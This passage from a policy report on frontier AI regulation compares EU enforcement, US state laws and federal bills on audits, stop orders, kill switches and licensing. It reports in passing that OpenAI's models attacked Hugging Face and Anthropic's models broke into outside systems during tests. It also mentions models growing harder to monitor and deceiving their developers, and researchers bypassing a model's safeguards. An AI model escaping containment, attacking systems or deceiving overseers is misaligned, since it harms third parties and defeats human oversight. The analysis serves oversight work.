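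This would be hard to copy for frontier models today because their auditors have few agreed standards to use, whereas a notified body can point to a list of legal requirements. There is also little experience to learn from, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Enforcement since August 2026

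The Commission's experience with Anthropic shows why compulsory access matters. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. During that wait, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access if it needed it once its new powers began.

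Those powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Until then, Mätzler had seen a very cooperative approach from the AI Office. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission also asked what access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The answers could show the Commission whether the Code's promise of external evaluation has any effect in practice.

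The first hard cases concern OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) cites in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

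On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as soon as that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining its powers, the Commission has publicly taken only the first step against them. This is a reasonable pace for a new enforcer, especially as only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), but it is slow compared with how fast developers release models. The open letter calls on the Commission to go further, using evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

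### Whether the Act covers internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic can raise the serious legal defence that the incidents happened during testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole law, shows that the July amendments kept two exemptions, one for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and one for "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers have argued that this puts both incidents beyond the Act.

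The Commission has at least three possible answers. The first is that the exemption for testing excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the models broke into real organisations. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exclusion applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The developers probably have the stronger argument here, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company set out to hold such a trial.

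The Commission could also look at when the tests took place, because the exemption protects only testing before release and would not cover tests on a model already on sale. The timing would have to be established separately for each model.

The third answer, which people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Act's preamble, developers are expected to evaluate a systemic-risk model, especially before its first release. That duty would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The Commission could therefore argue that the test itself was exempt but that the developer still had to assess the risks properly by the time it put the model on the market. This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it applies only to models that the developer eventually releases in the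 EU. A company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and never become subject to the duty.

Even if the Commission wins, it can do little about what happens inside a company. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern supply to the EU market, so a developer in California could comply with all three while its staff kept using the model. To change how a company contains its models during tests, the Commission would have to carry out an evaluation and then request risk-reduction measures under Article 93.

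## What US state laws and federal bills provide

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies, which the EU AI Act does not require. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring an audit. In Congress, several proposals would add a tougher examination and let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law as of 4 December 2026.

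### Illinois: a yearly audit

The Illinois law covers companies that train a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety framework and an independent audit take effect a year later.

From 2028 each of these developers must "annually retain" an auditor. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Its only deadline gives the developer 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that hired its first auditor late in 2028 could argue that it had met its duty, and the public might see no findings until 2029.

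The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe every material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have the power to apply it.

This compliance audit covers more than the developer's own promises. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which lists ten topics a framework must address, requires a public report on each new model and bans false statements about risk. The hypothetical developer with the 100-question quiz has no rule for internal use before release. Internal use is one of the ten topics, so an Illinois auditor could report that gap, but not the weakness of the quiz. The developer could close the gap by adding a paragraph that says its managers will consider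 the risks of internal use.

A developer violates Section 10 if it fails to hire an auditor, withholds materials the auditor reasonably needs, fails to publish the report or fails to comply with its own framework. A bad audit finding is evidence of a violation but not itself an offence, so the attorney general would still have to prove the violation. If a developer promised a month of attack testing and stopped after 25 days, it might argue that it had substantially complied, which is the standard the auditor reports against. The attorney general could answer that Section 10 requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, without the word "substantially".

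Section 10 also does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, and it gives no official the power to order a correction. A bad report could still make the developer's position worse the following year, because a developer that had been told about a deviation would struggle to defend a false statement about compliance as reasonable and made in good faith.

The attorney general may have trouble building a case from the report because the developer sends the state a redacted copy, and an official who asks for the report also gets access "with redactions". The developer may remove trade secrets and material bearing on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The bill also exempts unredacted reports held by the attorney general from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the office to obtain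 some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. A customer or rival who reads a damning audit report therefore cannot sue under it. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an auditor lists five deviations in one report, the two sides will presumably argue over whether they count as one violation or five.

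Illinois covers the internal use of frontier models, where the EU AI Act is weakest. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Developers write the summaries themselves, and the summaries are confidential, but they give the state some information about unreleased models between audits.

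### California and New York: the same duties without an auditor

Illinois took most of its law from two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a common template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Of the three, only Illinois requires an audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step further. A 2026 New York bill, S10373, would add an audit requirement there.

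In California, a developer that departs from its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the attorney general has to learn of the departure first. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had only published documents to work from, while an auditor would have seen OpenAI's test results. Breaking the framework is unlawful in both California and Illinois, and Illinois's main addition is an auditor with access to the evidence.

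That evidence could be useful outside Illinois. Developers generally train one model for the whole country. If they also use one framework, a deviation that an Illinois auditor reports probably violates California law too, and California's attorney general could open a case based on the published report. A developer could make this harder by adopting a separate framework for each state, much as Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for legal compliance.

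California's implementation of SB 53 may also influence Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One such choice is how strictly to read a developer's ambiguous promises. If California always accepts the developer's own reading of them, lawyers in Illinois will cite that as a precedent, though it would not bind an Illinois court.

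### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026 that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the draft's core into a separate bill within seven weeks. They introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill's record showed no further action as of 9 September. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted new rules on containing models, in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

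The federal bill has two tiers. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test covers companies that the Illinois law does not, such as a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models but sells very little. However, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development could fall under the Illinois law and not the federal bill.

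Both laws use the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is a strange choice because, as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and those models would fall outside the framework and the audit. Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

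Every large developer would need an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework, starting one year after the bill became law. This scope makes the audit slightly narrower than the one in Illinois.

Every six months, an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private auditor, would also assess the adequacy of each very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it found. The first assessment would not happen soon, because the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and applicants would then have to submit plans for approval.

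Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, considers this one of the bill's strengths, because detailed technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. But two IVOs could judge similar safeguards by different measures, and a developer with a bad report would surely point to a rival that passed an easier test. In an open letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory standards set by the government. The under secretary could narrow the gap between the two positions, since the bill also calls for minimum requirements for the assessments.

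The bill sets a timetable for what happens after an assessment. Suppose an IVO finishes its work on the invented developer on 1 March and concludes that the 100-question quiz is inadequate:

- By 15 March, 14 days later, the developer must respond in writing.
- By 22 March, after another 7 days, the IVO must give its opinion on whether the response is enough.
- By 31 March, 30 days after the assessment, the report must reach the regulator.
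- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the government.

This is quick by EU standards. But a developer that plans to launch on 20 March could do so before the regulator receives the report, because the timetable does not require the developer to wait.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A developer that sends its response ten days late could owe $10 million, while Illinois could demand at most $1 million for a first violation, however long it lasts. But the daily penalty does not apply to a prompt and honest reply that promises very little, even if the IVO calls it inadequate. A weak test is also not enough to prove the imminent danger that an emergency order requires.

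The regulations might fill this gap. Every IVO has to submit a procedure for "prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action", which suggests the IVO would tell the developer what to fix. The bill also requires the under secretary to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase appears among the licensing rules for IVOs, so it may refer to an IVO's failings and not a developer's. If the under secretary used such a rule to punish a developer for ignoring a correction, the developer would argue in court that Congress had never authorised this. Congress could avoid this dispute by adding a sentence to the bill that makes it a violation to miss an IVO's deadline without good reason.

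The federal FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than Illinois does. Illinois counts a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it in Illinois unless it fell under a separate clause on models that deceive their own developer. Under the federal definition, OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting it. The difference matters because an auditor may visit once a year, and the regulator depends on incident reports between visits.

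Employees are another source of information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill's July text for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations. The Illinois law provides such a channel for staff who work on critical safety risks.

### Representative Trahan's revision

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares the revision with two other proposals. The clearest change is that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

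The revision also lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan was still talking to him in early December, but that he had not formally joined the new version. The two changes may be connected, because the June draft and the July bill, which Trahan and Obernolte led together, both overrode state law.

The deadlines and daily penalty described above come from the July bill, so anyone relying on them should check the revised text. This Congress also has little time left, as it ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to start again.

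### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on 2 December. A discussion draft is a text for comment that its sponsors have not yet introduced as a bill. When the outline came out, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording from experts and safety leaders.

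The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. This resembles Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded outside evaluators, except that these evaluators would work for the government, so a developer could not threaten to take its business elsewhere. Evaluators could still become friends with the developer's staff, so cultural capture remains a concern, and some might hope for a better-paid job at the company they are testing.

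Under this draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the standard required a realistic test of a model's ability to break into a network, the developer that used a quiz would fail, whatever its own framework said. The regulator would have to prove that the model did not meet a published rule, which is much easier than proving that an expert's opinion is right. However, somebody would have to write those standards first.

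The standards could go beyond testing. Hashim and colleagues explain that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An evaluator could check the oversight rule by looking at who approved an experiment. The limits on capability growth would be harder to enforce, because the two sides would first need to agree on how to measure capabilities.

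The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If another company's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could presumably seek compensation without waiting for a regulator or an auditor to find fault. Such a claim can come only after the harm, so liability complements the power to block a release but cannot replace it. Liability also gives developers a new reason to worry about evaluators' written findings, since a victim's lawyers would want to see them.

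Jacobs also promises civil penalties for violations and emergency powers for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the draft became law on 1 January 2027, its main provisions would not begin until July 2028, six months after the audit requirement in Illinois. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three federal proposals but call this delay its biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators. Shortening the wait for the embedded evaluators alone would let them begin work while the standards were being drafted.

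The third proposal in their comparison, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release.

The main provisions compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Status | Outside examination | What follows a bad finding | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit | The attorney general may sue but must prove the underlying breach | $1 million, then $3 million |
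| **California SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | None | No audit, so no finding; the attorney general needs other evidence of a breach | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | None, though the 2026 bill S10373 would add an audit | The same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | Introduced 23 July 2026; revision announced 19 November | Annual compliance audit; for the largest developers, an adequacy assessment every six months | The developer must respond; the government can intervene if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation per day |
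| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 | Testing by government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce can block the release | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties |

### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by passing a federal statute. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the clause focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. All three state frontier laws fit that description. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

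The July FRONTIER Act took a narrower approach. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it would have overridden state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Illinois audit requirement might therefore have disappeared before anyone carried out an audit. States would have kept their powers over matters such as consumer protection and the protection of minors, and their attorneys general could have opted in to receive certain reports and referrals under the federal system. However, state legislatures could no longer have regulated the problems described in those reports.

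Anthropic also favours some preemption. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. The draft would override some state AI laws and rely on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and whom developers may pay. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stronger rules later.

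One good reason for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, even though its voters are only a small part of the people affected. Another is that if several states required audits with different standards, a developer might spend more effort reconciling the reports than fixing what the auditors found. Illinois applies the same reasoning within its borders by barring cities and counties from regulating AI.

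How much of a burden the states impose today is less clear. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging from the same three laws. The second description seems more accurate for the frontier laws themselves, because their definitions largely match and only one of the three states requires an audit. The argument from conflicting rules would be stronger if New York passed S10373 with different requirements for auditors.

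Opponents of preemption worry mainly about what Congress would offer in exchange. The September letter to Senate leaders calls for a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, and urges Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

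The July bill's compliance audits would start a year after enactment, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If a federal law also cancelled state duties as soon as it was enacted, developers could be under weaker supervision than before until the federal duties began. Congress could preempt state law without creating this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty started.

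By December 2026 the federal proposals had moved away from preemption. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

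Federal audit requirements would not necessarily force developers to undergo duplicate state and federal audits. The Illinois law requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the law's own, including on independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and Illinois will treat it as complying with the state law to the extent that it meets them. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could act even if federal officials decide not to.

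The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would probably qualify for this treatment. The SAFE AI Act is a harder case because Illinois asks for "independent third-party audits", and a government evaluator who works inside the company may not count as an independent third party. Unless Illinois amended that condition or interpreted it broadly, a developer could host federal evaluators all year and still have to hire a private auditor for Illinois.

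## Stopping a model or withdrawing a licence

Suppose an auditor reports on 1 March that the invented developer's 100-question quiz is worthless. The developer plans to launch its model on 20 March, and nobody knows whether the model can break into a company's network. If the law relies on stop orders, the regulator must show that the model is dangerous. It has no evidence of that, so the launch goes ahead. A licensing law moves the burden of proof to the developer, which has no evidence that the model is safe, so the launch waits.

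### Who has to make the case

The burden of proof matters more for frontier AI than for most products, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Under a stop-order law, the regulator has little evidence to use against a developer that tests little. A licensing law gives that developer a reason to test properly, because it would otherwise have little to support its application. But the applicant also chooses what to submit, and a regulator that can't run its own tests may end up approving applications based on how much documentation they contain.

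The main argument against licensing is delay. Take again the 100 new models of which auditors flag 15, including 3 that would each cause $10 billion of harm. At $500 million for three months, holding a model back costs about $167 million a month. With these invented figures, the results are:

| | Models held back | Cost of delay | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop order, if danger must be more likely than not** | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
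| **Stop order, if a 5% chance of danger is enough** | 15 for three months | $7.5 billion | $30 billion | $22.5 billion |
| **Licence with a one-month review** | 100 for one month, then 15 for three more | $24.2 billion | $30 billion | $5.8 billion |

The licence blocks the same three dangerous models as the more cautious stop order, but it costs more than three times as much because safe models must also wait for review. If the review took longer than about six weeks, the licence would cost more than the harm it prevented. The cost falls if the review runs alongside testing that the developer would do anyway.

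However, the stop order only achieves this result if the auditors report before release. It cannot prevent harm that has already happened by the time they report, whereas a licence makes the developer wait for the report. The case for licensing is therefore strongest where evidence tends to come late or where nobody can undo a release.

If overworked officials never review a model's file, the model can go ahead under a stop-order law but stays off the market under a licensing law. Licensing officials also have more reason to fear approving a model than refusing one, because a disaster caused by an approved model becomes widely known, while the people who would have benefited from a safe model seldom find out that it was refused.

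Under a licensing system, the developer bears the burden of proof only until the regulator grants the licence. After that, US administrative law generally puts the burden on whoever proposes an order. Before an agency starts withdrawing a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. A regulator that wants to withdraw a licence is therefore in much the same position as one that wants a stop order.

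When a licence expires, the developer has to apply again and show that the model is still safe enough. Because developers change their models so often, a frontier licence would need a term of months, not the years that the EU allows for its high-risk certificates.

### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text before the House of Representatives, lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a stop order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every company that has trained a frontier model, including those too small to need an audit.

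The secretary doesn't need an audit finding to act, but one could help. An independent verification organization has to send its assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the department would learn about the worthless quiz on 1 March, but the developer would have until 31 March to report its response. The department could demand an extra assessment in the meantime, though the developer could still launch before the assessors finished.

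Whether the secretary could stop the launch depends on how a court reads "present or impending catastrophic risk", the bill's definition of imminent danger. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present, but not the disaster. A government lawyer could argue that a model able to help build a biological weapon, with safeguards that anyone can bypass, meets this definition even if nobody has tried to misuse it. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. Congress could settle this by stating how soon the harm has to be. On either reading, the quiz alone would not be enough to stop the launch, because it doesn't measure what the model can do.

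The secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix it promptly afterwards. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

- The developer has until 11 March to apply for an expedited hearing.
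- If it applies on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide.
- The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after service, unless a final order replaces it first.
- If the secretary issues a final order on 10 April, that order lapses 90 days later, on 9 July.

A developer can shorten the provisional order by applying early, because the order also ends seven days after the secretary's decision. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the department misses its deadline by a day, the developer may release the model, and the secretary needs materially different facts to stop it again.

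The department must support a final order with a written finding, applying any methods the secretary has published for judging such risks and attaching the results. To renew the order for another 90 days, the secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time, so keeping a model off the market for a year would take at least four findings. The government has to prove its case again when a stop order expires, as a developer does when its licence expires. This is a reasonable protection against a temporary stop becoming permanent through neglect. If the developer has fixed nothing, the old evidence should still support a new finding.

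At the hearing, the developer can see all the information behind the order, but the secretary may choose the hearing officer. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order that lapses might therefore never come before a judge, and it would have cost the developer about $250 million at the hypothetical rate of $500 million for three months.

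The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order remains in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

Every order must state what would end it, including any corrective action that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, when the developer meets those conditions or when the imminent risk has passed. The developer may apply to have the order lifted, in whole or in part, at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. These rules give the developer a clear reason to repair the model and make it harder for officials to add new demands after the repair.

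A developer also can't escape the order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. Unless the order says otherwise, it covers versions that the developer has trained further, compressed or merged with another model. It also covers later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly acts with them in the prohibited activity. It probably wouldn't cover an unconnected rival that copied the model's abilities by training on its outputs.

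Violating the order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day, ten times the bill's maximum for breaking the audit rules, and a wilful violation is a crime. The civil penalty may not be enough on its own, because a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day. Court enforcement is the more effective threat. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the order and, unlike in most cases, doesn't have to prove that the violation would cause irreparable harm. A company that defied the court would risk punishment for contempt.

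### The kill switch bill

A stop order is of little use if the developer can't shut down its own model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

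A bipartisan bill would set maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. An auditor could test a switch in advance, which makes this requirement much easier to enforce than one that depends on forecasting danger.

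The two bills could conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could create an exception only if it expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills and the kill switch bill lacked such a reference, a developer could argue that a shutdown order from the Secretary of Homeland Security was unenforceable. Adding one sentence to either bill would prevent that dispute.

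### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of what his office called a major AI safety package (press release, Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in their comparison of federal bills, describe it as requiring approval before release, which would make it a licensing law for individual models. Schiff (2026) had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require AI companies to accept independent monitors. Such monitors could help with approval, because a regulator that has watched the testing doesn't have to rely on the applicant's summary.

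Under an approval rule, the developer with the quiz would have to produce better tests before it could launch on 20 March, even if nobody had proved its model dangerous. How much better depends on the standard for approval. If the developer has to show that catastrophe is impossible, no model will pass, and if it only has to file the results of its own tests, almost every model will. The law also has to specify whether an approval covers later updates. A developer may change a model every few weeks, so reviewing each small change would be unworkable, but a single approval for all future versions would soon cover models very different from the one reviewed.

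Rules for stopping a model also need to cover what happens when the regulator runs out of time. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for frontier regulation would require an evaluation by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. This resembles a licence, but it leaves the burden with the government. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, a shortage of evaluators could halt safe models along with dangerous ones.

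US merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, and an agency that objects must go to court to block the deal. A similar waiting period for frontier models would let the regulator see the audit before release without having to approve every model. The wait would have to be short because it would also delay safe models, but it would fix the main weakness of a stop order, that the evidence may arrive too late.

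*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block releases with a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act requires only registration, although it resembles a licensing rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement, renewed every year, lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement because the model is dangerous, or to cancel it after a bad audit. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion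 on AI development.

Registration can still help the secretary find out which legal entity runs a model and whom to contact, which matters because a section 8 order takes effect when the secretary serves it on the developer. The register could also show when a model has changed owners, because the developer must update its statement by the date of the transfer.

### The 18-day stop on Anthropic's models

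The US government has already taken a frontier model offline under export law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

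The order was a partial restriction, but it led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's account of the kill switch bill. Anthropic said the demonstration found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that outside testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. It objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). That objection is sound if the standard was that nobody could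 ever bypass the safeguards, since Anthropic doubted that any model could currently meet it. But the government did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell what standard it applied.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first returned to a select group of approved organisations, and that the public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement on 30 June that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. The June letter had made Anthropic need permission overnight, without the published criteria that a licensing law would normally contain.

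The stop produced a correction quickly. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely. A regulator relying on fines would have struggled to get the same agreement in 18 days. However, the speed is not evidence that the danger justified the harm to customers.

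Section 8 would have improved the procedure by giving Anthropic the preliminary basis for the order, a chance to fix the problem and a list of conditions for lifting the order. The hearing might not have helped much, because the secretary could have taken up to 30 days to decide. If Anthropic's version of the facts is right, the case fell far short of the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and the secretary could not lawfully have issued an order under section 8.

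The exclusivity rule in section 8, which bars other federal restrictions that rest substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk, would then have mattered. The government could have tried to avoid it by describing its concern as ordinary export control, so a repeat of June would still be possible. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

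### An aircraft and a nuclear plant

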